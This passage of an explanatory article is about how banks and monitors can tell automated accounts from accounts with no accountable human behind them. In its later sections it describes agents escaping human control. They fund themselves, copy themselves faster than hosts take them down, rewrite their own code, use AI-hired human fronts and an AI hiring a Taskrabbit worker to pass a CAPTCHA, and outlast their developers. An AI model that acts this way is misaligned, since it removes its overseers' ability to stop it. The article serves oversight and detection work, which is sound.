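# How to tell an automated account from an account with no accountable human behind it

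## What it means for an account to have an accountable human behind it

Banks and payment companies must know which people are behind the accounts they open, a duty called "know your customer". For most of banking history, the person who owned an account also operated it or paid a clerk to do so. Software now does much of that work. AI agents, systems that plan and carry out actions with little human input, already shop and pay on people's behalf. Some hold money in cryptocurrency wallets, where whoever has the secret key controls the funds. Anyone monitoring accounts for an AI that acts on its own therefore has to distinguish it from the large amount of software that acts for someone.

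A shop owner sells posters online and leaves the purchasing to an agent. Customers pay in through the day, and at all hours the agent pays a printer and a cloud company, renews subscriptions and occasionally hires a freelance designer. Another poster business has similar income and expenses, but an agent runs it alone. The person who launched it has gone, and nobody else has access. The two businesses' account statements could be hard to tell apart. But if a payment looks wrong, an investigator can phone the shop owner, who can explain it or switch the agent off, whereas the other business has nobody to call.

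The masterless poster seller is invented but plausible. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a paper on agents whose owners die, describes agents that trade or sell analysis, keep their earnings in their own wallets, and spend them on the computing and storage they need to keep running. Some run inside sealed hardware that generates its own keys. Responsibility is then spread across model suppliers, chip makers and computing networks, none of which can stop the agent. Even with an ordinary shopping agent, a bank may see what the software spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a bankers' conference.

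### Automation, agents and principals

Automation means that software rather than a person operates an account, as with a standing order for rent or a payroll script. AI agents are a narrower category. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines them as systems that can plan and act independently, operate without step-by-step human control, and pursue a goal with minimal intervention. A payroll script follows a fixed path, whereas an agent's underlying model works out the steps as it goes. To count as an agent in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents in use, a system must be able to handle an objective as loose as "make money", and it must change things in the world through tools, not merely converse.

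The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf and under whose authority an account or agent acts. Stephen T, a fraud practitioner, proposes nearly the same definition in *Response to Consultation*, a reply to the Financial Stability Board, and warns that an agent can carry a valid "verified" credential while the principal named on it is fictitious. The payments industry has begun to work on such credentials. Gordon (2026), in *‘Know your agent’*, reports that Visa, Mastercard and Ant International started on a shared framework for recognising trusted agents in September 2026, and quotes an Ant executive on what banks will have to ask: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" Recognising an agent answers only the first of these questions, so a bank would still have to establish who the agent belongs to and who authorised it.

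Since an organisation can be a principal, the word alone does not lead to a human being. For that, the account needs an accountable human principal, someone who meets three conditions:

1. The person is real and identified, a particular human being and not an invented name.
2. The person authorised the activity or can stop it.
3. Others can reach the person and make them answer for it.

If nobody meets all three conditions, the account has no principal. For instance, the principal may never have existed or may have lost control.

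An account meets the second condition if someone either authorised what it is doing or can stop it. A bookkeeper who never approved a purchase but can block the card passes, and so does an owner who approved a transfer that has already left. The authorisation has to cover what the account is doing now. If somebody launched an agent two years ago and has since lost the keys, they authorised the launch, but it would be a stretch to say that they authorised this morning's payments. Looser instructions make it harder to tell what the owner authorised. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect people to give agents ever more general orders, such as "go make $1 million", and doubt that users will have reliable means of limiting what happens next. An owner who gives an order like that still passes if they keep a working off switch.

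A person can be accountable for an account without owing damages for what it does. Hadfield and Koh observe that few legal systems hold people liable for actions they could not foresee or control, and that the ordinary law of agency limits a principal's liability to acts within the agent's authority. The poster shop's owner might therefore owe nothing for a bizarre purchase, but she is still accountable because an investigator can ask her about it and she can prevent the next one. An owner too poor to pay a judgment is accountable too, since someone can still question them and order a halt.

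### Companies and trusts

A company is not a human being, so its account can meet the requirement for an accountable human only through the people behind the company. Rules against money laundering call these people beneficial owners, meaning the natural persons who ultimately own or control a customer, even through other companies. The entry *Beneficial owner* in the Central Bank of Bahrain's rulebook states that only a natural person can be an ultimate beneficial owner. For a trust, the entry lists the settlor who put the property in, the trustees who manage it, any protector, the beneficiaries, and anyone else who exercises ultimate effective control.

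Beneficial ownership and accountability overlap, but they are not the same. A six-year-old beneficiary of a family trust counts as a beneficial owner, but she could not answer an investigator's questions about a payment. The accountable person is the trustee. In a company, it is usually a director or a controlling shareholder. Blycha and colleagues point out that a corporation acts through its board and that its officers can be personally liable, which keeps legal responsibility "tethered to identifiable humans". According to *The Agent Economy* (2026), an agent that operates through a shell company or a trust still depends on human directors or beneficiaries. However, those humans may be involved only on paper.

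### Who operates the account, and who answers for it

Who operates an account and who answers for it are separate facts, and they combine in four ways.

| | With an accountable human principal | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Operated by hand | A tenant pays the rent from her phone | A student whom a stranger hired online opens an account and forwards whatever arrives |
| Operated by software | The poster shop's agent pays the printer at 3 a.m. | The masterless agent sells posters and pays for its own servers |

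An automation marker is any observable sign that software rather than a person operates an account, such as activity at all hours. These markers can distinguish automated accounts from those operated by a person. But the accounts that should cause concern are those with no accountable human behind them, and some of these show no automation markers. One such account shows none because the student who operates it logs in from her own phone, mistypes amounts and sleeps at night.

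Her account is classed as one without a principal, even though she is a real person whom the bank can reach and who could close the account tomorrow. She did not decide where the money goes and does not know what it is for, so she could not explain the activity to a detective. Closing her account would not stop that activity, because the stranger can hire somebody else by the evening. She may well face prosecution for her own part in it, but whoever gave the orders remains out of reach.

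An account operated by a human may still have an AI directing it. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Denton recalls that in 2023 GPT-4 hired a person through the errand service Taskrabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep software out. An AI that can do this could presumably also hire someone to operate an account, and a monitor that looks only for machine-like behaviour would not flag that account.

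### Thin identity, and the person the law assumes

In *How to Count AIs*, the legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use the term "thin identity" for tying every action an AI takes to some human principal. Accounts with no accountable human behind them lack this link. The paper illustrates the difficulty of establishing it with a story set in 2030. A home assistant offers to speed up a family's internet connection, makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later, two FBI agents visit the family because their home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the software agents involved no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection. A court can't consider whether a human was careless until somebody works out which human sent which software agent.

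Arbel and colleagues compare thin identity to know-your-customer rules, which tie each transaction to an identifiable person. They also expect people to resist thin identity. Anyone who uses an agent risks liability for what it does, so even an honest user has some reason to prefer an agent that is hard to trace, and starting a new copy of a model is far easier than stealing a human identity. They don't measure how often people act on these incentives, but their argument suggests that some missing links between agents and people will be deliberate.

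They contrast thin identity with "thick" identity, which means identifying an AI agent as a distinct, lasting entity with coherent goals. They think the law will need both, because humans cannot foresee or supervise everything their agents do. They propose an "algorithmic corporation" that AIs would run and identifiable humans would own. Someone monitoring an account mostly doesn't need to establish thick identity, because if a named person can explain the payments and stop them, it hardly matters whether one model or forty placed the orders.

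Courts have managed without a doctrine of thin identity because older law already assumes a person on each side of a transaction. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) quotes the American Restatement of Agency, a standard summary of the case law, which defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which one agrees to act on the other's behalf "and subject to the principal's control". Software cannot agree to anything in that sense. Agency law also encourages agents to disclose their principals, so that the other party can judge whom they are dealing with and know whom to hold liable. Hadfield and Koh trace the assumption much further back, to the surnames that the Qin dynasty imposed to collect taxes and to the registration that let an Athenian citizen own land and use the courts. Nobody has yet built a comparable register for AI agents.

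In 2024, Air Canada argued that its website chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own misstatements to a customer. The tribunal called the argument remarkable and held the airline responsible, as Blycha and colleagues recount. It could do so because an airline operated the chatbot. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical start-up founder who gives a team of agents their first instructions and then leaves them unsupervised, and argues that even this known, living person would be hard to hold liable for what the agents do next. Blycha and colleagues call the general problem the "legal attribution gap". Current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it.

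### Why this matters for watching AI

A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, and money would help it pursue almost any goal. Denton lists some of what an AI with access to payments could buy: computing power on which to copy itself, human help with tasks it cannot do alone, and advertising to shift public opinion. Computing power matters most because, as Arbel and colleagues note, an AI cannot run without it.

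Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write down the condition under which an agent no longer needs a human to fund it. Over some period, say a week, its expected revenue E[R] must at least equal its operating cost C:

E[R] ≥ C = C(model use) + C(tools) + C(cloud servers) + C(transaction fees) + C(failed attempts)

Past that point, cutting off the sponsor's money no longer stops the agent, although whoever hosts it can still shut it down. They call an agent fully self-sovereign if it can also adapt as conditions change and copy itself to new hosts faster than anyone removes the copies. Such an agent can continue without any human. They knew of none in April 2026, which they attributed partly to agents' unreliability over long stretches of work. Blycha and colleagues note that by October, researchers at Anthropic were warning that AI models may be able to replicate themselves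 without access to a data centre.

The usual remedies all need a person who can be questioned, fined, sued or arrested. Riedl and Desai observe that human agents who misbehave face financial and even criminal penalties, while software agents do not. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) makes the same point about agent-controlled wallets, which cannot bear legal responsibility under existing American law when something goes wrong.

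Freezing a bank account is one remedy that works even when no person is behind the account. Denton thinks this could serve as a "kill switch", because payments pass through a few large institutions that can observe and block them, and even cryptocurrency mostly has to pass through an exchange before it buys much. Qu and colleagues likewise suggest attaching legal obligations to an agent's funds, so that authorities could seize them. But freezing every account that looks automated would shut down the poster shop along with the agent that has no one behind it. A telephone call is far less disruptive, and the three-part test checks whether anyone is there to take it.

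An accountable owner does not guarantee good behaviour. Denton mentions a Washington Post journalist whose shopping agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking first. The agent exceeded its instructions, a mild form of misalignment, but the journalist noticed and could stop it. A missing principal also doesn't prove that an AI is in charge. Human criminals hide behind invented names and hired fronts too, and they probably make up most of the right-hand column today. But if an AI were acting on its own through an account without a principal, nobody would be in a position to notice or stop it.

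How much a single sign should change an investigator's view depends on the base rate and the likelihood ratio. The base rate is the share of all accounts that belong to the class the investigator is looking for. If 100 accounts in a million have no principal, the base rate is 1 in 10,000. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a sign appears in accounts without a principal than in accounts with one. If a sign appears in 60 per cent of accounts without a principal and 20 per cent of accounts with one, its likelihood ratio is 3. A sign equally common in both has a ratio of 1 and doesn't help distinguish them.

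## Why signs of machine operation do not show that nobody is responsible

The usual signs of automation are activity at all hours, payments at exactly regular intervals, form entries faster than anyone can type, logins from data centres, and a browser that records no mouse or keyboard use. These signs can work well for detecting software. Curtis (2026), in *Who actually trades stablecoins on a DEX*, studied eighteen months of trades in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrency tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. Software traders stood out from people because they traded almost every day and across many venues.

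A detector of automation would flag both a poster shop whose owner uses software to run its account and a rival shop with nobody responsible for it. When few owners used software, it rarely flagged their accounts. As more owners hand their accounts to software agents, a flag becomes weaker evidence that nobody is responsible, even if the detector never makes a mistake.

### A worked example

Suppose that a bank has 10,000,000 accounts, that 100 of them have no principal, and that software operates all 100. The bank's detector flags 95 per cent of automated accounts and 1 per cent of manual ones. These numbers are assumed, to keep the arithmetic simple. The table compares a bank where software operates 2 per cent of all accounts with one where it operates 60 per cent.

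| (assumed numbers) | 2% of accounts automated | 60% of accounts automated |
|---|---|---|
| Automated accounts | 200,000 | 6,000,000 |
| Automated accounts flagged | 190,000 | 5,700,000 |
| Manual accounts flagged | 98,000 | 40,000 |
| All flags | 288,000 | 5,740,000 |
| Flagged accounts with no principal | 95 | 95 |
| Flags that are right | about 1 in 3,000 | about 1 in 60,000 |
| Likelihood ratio | about 33 | about 1.7 |

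The detector catches the same 95 accounts at both banks, but it raises twenty times as many flags at the second. If each flag took five minutes to review, one analyst would need about 13 working years to review the flags at the first bank and about 265 at the second.

Before any flag, an account at either bank has a 1 in 100,000 chance of having no principal. A flag multiplies that chance by about 33 at the first bank and by less than 2 at the second. To see why, let *a* stand for the share of accounts with a principal that software operates. Then:

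likelihood ratio = 0.95 / (0.95*a* + 0.01(1 − *a*))

The top of the fraction is the chance that the detector flags an account without a principal, and the bottom is the chance that it flags an account with one. The ratio is about 33 when *a* is 2 per cent, 1.7 at 60 per cent and 1.1 at 90 per cent. If software operates every account, the top and bottom are both 0.95 and the ratio is 1, so a flag is no evidence of whether an account has a principal.

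A better detector would hardly help. A perfect one, which flagged every automated account and no manual ones, would have a likelihood ratio of 1/*a*. At the second bank, where *a* is 0.6, that is still about 1.7.

The example also favours the detector by assuming that all 100 accounts look automated. The student who forwards money for a stranger shows no automation markers. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* that AI browsers which mimic human behaviour routinely get past traditional filters too. If half of the 100 accounts looked manual for either reason, the detector would flag only about 48 of them. The likelihood ratio at the second bank would then fall to about 0.84, so a flagged account would be slightly less likely than an average one to lack a principal.

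### How much activity is already automated

A real bank could resemble either column, depending on what share of its accounts software operates. Most published figures on automation measure something else, such as website requests or dollars moved.

The most data is available on web traffic. According to Tom's Hardware's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* (2026), the internet company Cloudflare put the bot share of requests for web pages at 57.5 per cent in June 2026. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that, in Cloudflare's data for the third quarter of 2026, bots made 35.5 per cent of all requests, including those for images and scripts. Much of the gap probably arises because a person who opens one page usually triggers many of these smaller requests, whereas a bot that only collects text can skip them.

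*Bad Bot Report 2026*, by Imperva, a security firm owned by the French group Thales, reports that bots made up 53 per cent of web traffic in 2025, up from 51 per cent in 2024. Nobody can see the whole web, and even Cloudflare has only "more than 20%" of it behind its network, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*.

The date when bots overtook people is also uncertain. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, announced the crossover in June 2026 but called the data "a bit messy". PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic* had already reported that people made only 43.5 per cent of page requests on Cloudflare's network during 2025. The figures also depend on how a company classifies traffic. Cloudflare's daily bot share across all requests rose from about 33 to about 40 per cent during September 2026, and TechnologyChecker suspects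 that a change in classification caused the jump.

These figures do not show what share of users or accounts are automated, since a single crawler can send millions of requests. They also mostly describe automation other than AI agents. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) reports that traffic from AI agents grew by 7,851 per cent in a year, but it started from a very low level. According to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, a summary of the same data, agents that carry out tasks in a browser produced about 1.7 per cent of AI-driven traffic in 2025, and AI-driven traffic is only a part of all automated traffic.

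Software makes most stablecoin transfers by value. *Stablecoin Payments* (Batra, Zevin and colleagues, 2026), a Boston Consulting Group paper, starts with about $62 trillion of transfers on public blockchains in 2025. It removes about $50 trillion attributed to bots, likely bots and internal transactions, and another $7.5 trillion in intermediate steps. Of the $4.2 trillion left, it classifies $350–550 billion as payments for goods and services.

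The $50 trillion figure is too broad to measure bots. It includes some transfers between blockchains and every wallet with at least 1,000 transactions or $10 million of volume in any thirty days, so a company treasurer who moved $10 million by hand would count as a likely bot. It is also a sum of money, and a few accounts can move a great deal of it. Curtis found that on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, 0.17 per cent of trading addresses moved 63 per cent of the stablecoin volume on decentralised exchanges. Anyone who read the $50 trillion as a share of accounts could badly overestimate the number of automated accounts.

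There is less evidence on ordinary payments. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes the adoption of AI agents in payments as early and still limited. It does not estimate the share of payments that are recurring, initiated by machines, or initiated by AI agents. Recurring payments such as rent and subscriptions are clearly common, but they do not require an AI agent.

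Several figures that seem to measure agents' payments measure something looser:

- PYMNTS's *Why It’s Time to Know Your Agent* passes on a claim by the head of an identity company that agents were "driving" over $22 billion in online sales by Black Friday 2025. That could include purchases that people completed themselves after an agent's recommendation.
- Biometric Update's *Agentic AI pushes financial sector toward continuous identity* cites an analysis by LexisNexis Risk Solutions in which traffic from agents rose 450 per cent in 2025, mainly through card payments and logins to gaming and gambling sites. This is a growth rate with no starting level.
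- Osmonbekov reports that at Alpaca, a brokerage that customers reach through their own software, agents' share of monthly requests went from single digits in late 2025 to 30 per cent in early 2026. Requests to a broker presumably include price checks as well as trades.

A bank therefore has to find out for itself which column it belongs in. The denominator of the likelihood ratio is the share the detector flags among accounts with a principal. The bank can measure this directly by running its detector over a random sample of accounts, then confirming by phone which of them have an accountable owner. It would need to repeat the measurement, since the result could change within a year if customers take up agents quickly.

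### From "human or bot?" to "who authorised this agent?"

People who defend websites ran into this problem before banks did. *Using KYAPay Tokens*, a July 2026 draft internet standard by Agarwal, Jones and Thumma, describes how their question changed. For most of the web's history, they wanted to know whether a request came from a human or a bot, and they tried to keep bots out with firewalls and "bot managers".

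That was too crude, because some bots are useful. A shop wants search engines to read its pages, and it may pay a monitoring service to check every few minutes that the site is up. Defenders therefore began to sort visitors into humans, good bots and bad bots. They could recognise many of the good bots because search companies, for example, have little reason to disguise theirs.

This scheme also works poorly for AI agents. An agent booking someone's flight may connect from a data centre and lack the traits of an ordinary browser, as an attacker's software does. PPC Land's *AI agents are now buying things and fraud looks identical* (2026) describes shopping agents whose actions are mechanically indistinguishable from the attacks that security teams spent years learning to block. A list of good bots doesn't help much, since an honest shopper and a thief could use the same agent software.

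Agarwal and colleagues propose to group people who act directly with people who act through an agent, and to separate both from software that no identified person or organisation authorised. The question becomes "did a verified human authorize this agent?" A KYAPay token, a signed statement that identifies the principal, the agent and the company that runs the agent, would provide the answer. The draft is a work in progress, and Agarwal works for Skyfire, which is developing the token and so has a commercial interest in the new question. The question is still close to the one that matters for accounts, but the draft accepts an organisation as the principal, so in some cases the token would not identify a natural person.

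Other companies have also changed their categories, though not all in the same way. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* reports that Thales now treats AI agents as a third kind of automated traffic, alongside good and bad bots. Cloudflare lets site owners set separate rules for AI bots that index pages, bots that collect training data, and agents that act in real time on a person's behalf. Imperva wants businesses to ask whether traffic fits what they intend, whoever or whatever sends it.

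Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) argues that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans", so websites should judge visitors by how they behave. Cloudflare favours anonymous credentials, which would let visitors prove a good record at a site without revealing who they are. It is also working with Mozilla, Google and Microsoft on PACT, a protocol that would verify that traffic is legitimate without tracking users, according to The Next Web's *Dead internet theory becomes measurable fact as AI agents flood the web*.

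For a newspaper's website this may well be the better approach, because readers have good reasons to stay anonymous and the publisher rarely needs to phone them. It would not work for financial accounts. The masterless poster seller could pay every bill on time for years, and there would still be nobody to call when something went wrong. Cloudflare acknowledges the conflict in general terms, saying that access to the internet can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but that a system can have only two of the three. If an account's principal is to be traceable, the principal cannot be anonymous, at least to the bank.

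### Payment controls that expect a person to approve

Davidovic and Tourpe point out that banks' own controls also assume human users who explicitly approve transactions. These controls include know-your-customer checks and multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof such as a code from a phone. In one example they give, a buyer tells an agent to get the latest book on some topic as soon as any shop has it, at the best price. The agent might find one three weeks later, and if the buyer has let it pay without asking again, nobody approves that particular purchase.

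According to Davidovic and Tourpe, most payment rules require that a bank can trace each payment order to an instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised agent. A standing order meets this requirement fairly easily, because the owner chose the amount, the payee and the date in advance. The book buyer chose none of these, so authorisation rests on a general mandate, and existing law is unclear about how much such a mandate covers.

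A missing approval is therefore no longer much of a warning to a monitor. An account that pays for months without anyone entering a code may belong to an owner who set limits and left the agent to make the payments. A completed approval may not be very reassuring either, because an agent with access to its owner's messages might be able to read the code and enter it.

Davidovic and Tourpe also say that traditional fraud models, which rely on patterns in human behaviour, become ineffective when agents initiate transactions. Suppose a model has learned that the poster shop's owner buys paper on weekday afternoons. Her new agent buys it at 4 a.m. on a Sunday because the price has dropped, and the model raises an alarm. "Ineffective" may be too strong, since a bank could train a new model on the habits of agents, and Davidovic and Tourpe don't report testing either kind of model. But the new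 model would only detect departures from an agent's habits, not whether the agent had an owner.

Their remedy is to authenticate both the agent's identity and the authority its user delegated to it. Agarwal and colleagues, working from web security, reached essentially the same conclusion. Both groups treat machine operation as normal and look for the person behind it.

### When automation markers still help

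Banks still have reason to look for automation. Cloudflare criticises the human-or-bot question but maintains that the ability to detect automation "remains critical", for instance to recognise attacks. Markers can also help find accounts without a principal, under certain conditions.

Signs of machine operation are most useful where automation is rare. Software may operate most of a bank's business accounts but hardly any of its savings accounts for children. In a group where one account in a thousand is automated, the detector from the worked example would have a likelihood ratio of about 87. A bank can use this difference if it measures each group separately and keeps the measurements up to date. A flag would still only be a reason to investigate further. At the first bank in the example, where the ratio is 33, about 2,999 of every 3,000 flagged accounts have a principal.

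The absence of a flag can also be useful. At the second bank, the detector leaves 4,260,000 accounts unflagged, and only five of them have no principal, so an investigator could set them aside and miss little. But this works only if software visibly operates all 100 accounts that have no principal. If half of those looked manual, setting aside the unflagged accounts would exclude about 52 of the 100.

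Signs of machine operation are also useful for checking what customers have told the bank. Suppose a bank asks each customer whether software will operate the account, and one who answered "no" makes payments every eleven minutes, day and night. The bank can then compare this account with others that customers declared manual. If software operates 1 per cent of those, the example's detector has a likelihood ratio of about 49, however common automation is across the whole bank.

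That number assumes that accounts without a principal are also declared manual. It also assumes that the declaration is recent and that customers lose nothing by admitting they use an agent. Otherwise, honest customers will answer "no" out of caution, or forget to update their answer when they install a shopping assistant, and the ratio will fall. The bank first learns that the declaration is wrong. The next step is to ask the customer why, and failure to answer would be stronger evidence than the payments were.

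Markers also help to find accounts that an intruder has taken over from the real owner. Attackers often use software to try stolen passwords at many sites. Banks have particular reason to watch for this, since Imperva reports that financial services suffered 46 per cent of all account takeover incidents in 2025 but received only 24 per cent of bot attacks.

TechnologyChecker's figures from Cloudflare hint at how closely automated logins and stolen passwords go together. They cover the logins that Cloudflare checks against known password leaks:

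| 2026 | Automated share of checked logins | Share using a compromised password |
|---|---|---|
| June | 86.7% | 54.7% |
| July | 69.4% | 44.6% |
| August | 50.5% | 21.5% |
| September (provisional) | 51.5% | 20.2% |

TechnologyChecker attributes the decline to a change in which logins Cloudflare inspects, so the decline doesn't show that password theft became rarer. The data do suggest that automated logins were much more likely than others to involve a stolen password. But they cover only four months, come from a single company, and describe websites in general, so they can't establish how strong the link is at banks.

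Hijacking is easier to detect than the absence of an accountable person because the bank can compare an account's current activity with its past activity. If a customer has logged in from the same phone for six years and software suddenly empties the account from a data centre, the change is suspicious even at a bank where most accounts are automated. The bank can also usually ask the real owner whether the activity is theirs.

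Ordinary use of agents will weaken this sign too, because an owner who switches to an agent also produces a sudden change. Agarwal and colleagues note that tools that guard against takeovers have not been able to distinguish a person's own session, an agent session that the person started, and an unauthorised automated session. A sudden change remains useful for detecting takeovers as long as few owners switch in any given month, or the bank has a record of who did.

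### The cost of blocking the wrong accounts

Bot detectors already obstruct people who have done nothing wrong. Cloudflare describes legitimate users who don't behave as websites expect humans to, including a visually impaired person using a screen reader, employees whose company routes their traffic through a proxy, and someone who automates a late-night ticket purchase. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which bot detectors mistakenly hindered 7 to 15 per cent of real traffic.

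A website's mistake may make a visitor solve an extra puzzle, but freezing an account by mistake can do much more damage. The poster shop can't pay its printer, its website may go down when the hosting payment bounces, and a larger firm could miss payroll. If the second bank in the example froze every flagged account, it would cut off 5,739,905 accounts with a principal to stop 95 without one, and it would still miss five accounts without a principal.

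Website operators face a milder version of the same choice. Agarwal and colleagues say that without a reliable sign of authorisation, operators either block legitimate agents, making them useless to their owners, or relax their defences and let malicious bots in. Many seem to be blocking more. TechnologyChecker found that 36 per cent of responses to crawlers in July 2026 were error codes of a type that can signal a refusal, up from 14 per cent a year earlier, though codes of this type can also mean that a page doesn't exist.

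Heavy blocking could also make the markers less reliable. If a bank freezes accounts because they look automated, honest owners have a reason to make their agents look human by adding random pauses and keeping them to office hours. They would then be using the same disguises as an agent with no owner, and would have good reason not to tell the bank about their software.

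## How an account comes to have no accountable human

An account can lack an accountable human for four reasons: nobody was ever responsible for it, the named owner is invented, the named owner is a front for someone else, or a real owner has died, left or lost the keys. A monitor also has to recognise a fifth case, in which a real owner is still in charge but does not know what the software is doing. The table applies the three-part test to the named owner, if there is one.

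| Situation | Real and identified? | Authorised the activity, or can stop it? | Reachable and answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No principal ever existed | No | No | No |
| The principal is invented | No | No | No |
| The principal is a front | Yes | No | Only for their own part |
| The principal has died or left | Yes | Not any more | No |
| The principal has lost the keys | Yes | Not any more | Yes |
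| The principal is unaware | Yes | Yes, they can stop it | Yes |

### What each situation looks like from outside

Banks ask for a name, so it is hard to open a bank account that never had a principal. A cryptocurrency wallet needs only a secret key, which software can generate for itself. If the masterless poster seller agent copies itself and gives the copy a wallet, no person has ever held that wallet's key. Whoever launched the original agent did not authorise what copies of its copies buy. The wallet's first deposit would come from another wallet run by software, and much of its spending would go on computing. Neither sign is conclusive, since a company might fund wallets for its own agents in the same way.

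An agent could open a bank account by inventing an owner, as fraudsters do when they build synthetic identities from real and made-up details. The fraudster may fully control the account, but nobody knows who the fraudster is, so no single person meets all three conditions. An invented owner may have little history from before the account opened, or share a phone number with several other supposed customers.

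A front is a real person, such as a student who forwards money for a stranger. She passes an identity check, but money tends to leave her account soon after it arrives. If the stranger logs in to her account directly, the same device may also have been used to log in to the accounts of people she has never met.

Human criminals probably hold most of the accounts registered to invented owners or fronts, so an investigator who finds one should expect an ordinary crime. But an AI could use the same tricks. Qu and colleagues note that platforms such as RentaHuman already let AI agents hire people for tasks in the physical world.

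When an owner dies or disappears, logins, replies to letters and updates to contact details stop, while payments continue. A real but passive owner, who leaves an automated account alone for long periods, produces much the same pattern. An owner who has lost the keys may still answer every question but be unable to stop the account's activity. Loss of control is usually temporary at a bank, which can reset a password or hand control to an executor, but nobody can restore control of a wallet whose only key is gone.

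An unaware owner leaves none of these traces. Suppose the poster shop's agent starts renting extra servers for some purpose of its own, and the owner sees the monthly total and assumes hosting has become more expensive. The account has a principal who is identified and reachable, and she could switch the agent off in a minute if she knew. So the only clue is the spending, which does not fit what she thinks the agent is for.

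### How a self-sovereign agent would keep itself going

Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence leading to a self-sovereign agent, which can keep running without any human. At the first level, a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and money, and can stop the agent by revoking a password. Each later level removes one way of stopping it.

The agent reaches the second level when it earns enough to cover its costs, perhaps by freelancing, trading or publishing. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that reportedly wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. Customers pay into a cryptocurrency wallet, and the agent spends from it on models and servers whose sellers accept cryptocurrency. The wallet matters because an agent has no legal identity and would struggle to open a bank account. The agent still runs in one place, so the company that hosts it can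 shut it down no matter how much money it has.

At the third level the agent copies itself. Once it has saved enough, it rents another server, transfers its code, keys and memory, and starts the copy, which can then earn and copy itself in turn. The line of copies survives if new ones start faster than anyone removes them:

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

If hosting companies remove five copies a week and the agents start six, the number of running copies grows by one a week, even if no single copy lasts long. An investigator who gets one server shut down then achieves very little.

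At the fourth level, the agent can also adapt, for example when a website bans it or a profitable trick stops working. It monitors its results, proposes a change to its own methods or code, tests the change, and puts it into use. If the change makes things worse, the agent reverses it.

All of this can happen without an AI rebelling. Qu and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that keep pursuing the goal their developer set, such as making money. The developer can lose interest, and an agent that pays its own bills will keep running. Its account's principal has then left, and the accounts run by its copies may never have had one.

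The developer may also want to keep the profits. Qu and colleagues compare three arrangements for the copies' money. Each copy has its own wallet, all the copies share one with the developer, or each has a private wallet but pays the developer a kind of tax. They expect the shared and taxed versions to appear first, because someone profits from them. Tracing the money from early self-funding agents would therefore probably still lead to a human. With a shared wallet, that human could also hinder the agents by withdrawing the funds.

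### What still stands in the way

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues saw several remaining barriers, including agents' frequent failure to finish whole jobs to a professional standard. On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, a leading agent succeeded at only 2.5 per cent. That figure is from a 2025 paper, and models have improved quickly since, so it is a poor guide to what an agent could earn today.

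Another barrier is that an agent can complete a job and still lose money on it. Benchmarks rarely measure both revenue and cost, so it is hard to know which agents could support themselves. Running costs also vary widely. One cheap model costs about a dollar an hour to run, according to its developer, while elaborate agent systems use far more computing.

Long tasks are difficult for an agent because it builds on its own earlier output, so a small early mistake can spoil everything after it. An agent that changes its own code can also break something that used to work. Qu and colleagues think these problems will delay self-sovereign agents but not prevent them, because an agent only needs to be profitable in some narrow line of work.

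A project called EternalSeedBox has tested the copying step separately. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, describe rented servers that share freely licensed videos and pay their own rent in Bitcoin. Every twelve hours, each server applies a few fixed rules:

- If it has less than two days of rent left, it sends its remaining Bitcoin to the richest live server and lets its lease end.
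- If it has less than thirty days left, it buys more.
- If it could pay for a new server and still have a reserve, normally ninety days, it starts one and gives it 40 per cent of the Bitcoin it has left.

Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the real software against replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server marketplace. With €10,000 and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers before the money ran out on day 153. With simulated income, the fleet kept between 40 and 80 servers running over 510 days, adding 268 and losing 190. The experiment shows that software can handle the renting, paying and copying. It is much weaker evidence that such a fleet could earn enough to cover its costs, because the simulation supplied the income.

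Each new server in the fleet inherited a slightly altered version of its parent's financial caution. Dogariu and Pouwelse, who designed the fleet, expected the more cautious lines of servers to survive better when income paused. They did not, and the less cautious lines reproduced faster, so the fleet drifted toward less caution.

The operator keeps considerable power over the fleet, although Dogariu and Pouwelse describe it as needing no human operator once the first server is running. A server about to shut down sends its money to the operator's wallet if it finds no other servers. Every server also checks a shared code repository once a minute and installs any changes, so one edit could presumably shut down the whole fleet, even though nobody has ever held the keys to the newer servers' wallets. Dogariu and Pouwelse plan to remove the operator's wallet, and others are developing a voting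 system for code changes. If both happened, the operator could lose that control without anything unusual appearing in the payments.

### Conway's Automaton, as advertised and as documented

In February 2026, the developer Sigil Wen released Automaton, open-source software for agents that are supposed to pay their own running costs. Conway Research's *Automaton*, the project's description, says there is "No human operator required" and that an agent that cannot pay stops existing.

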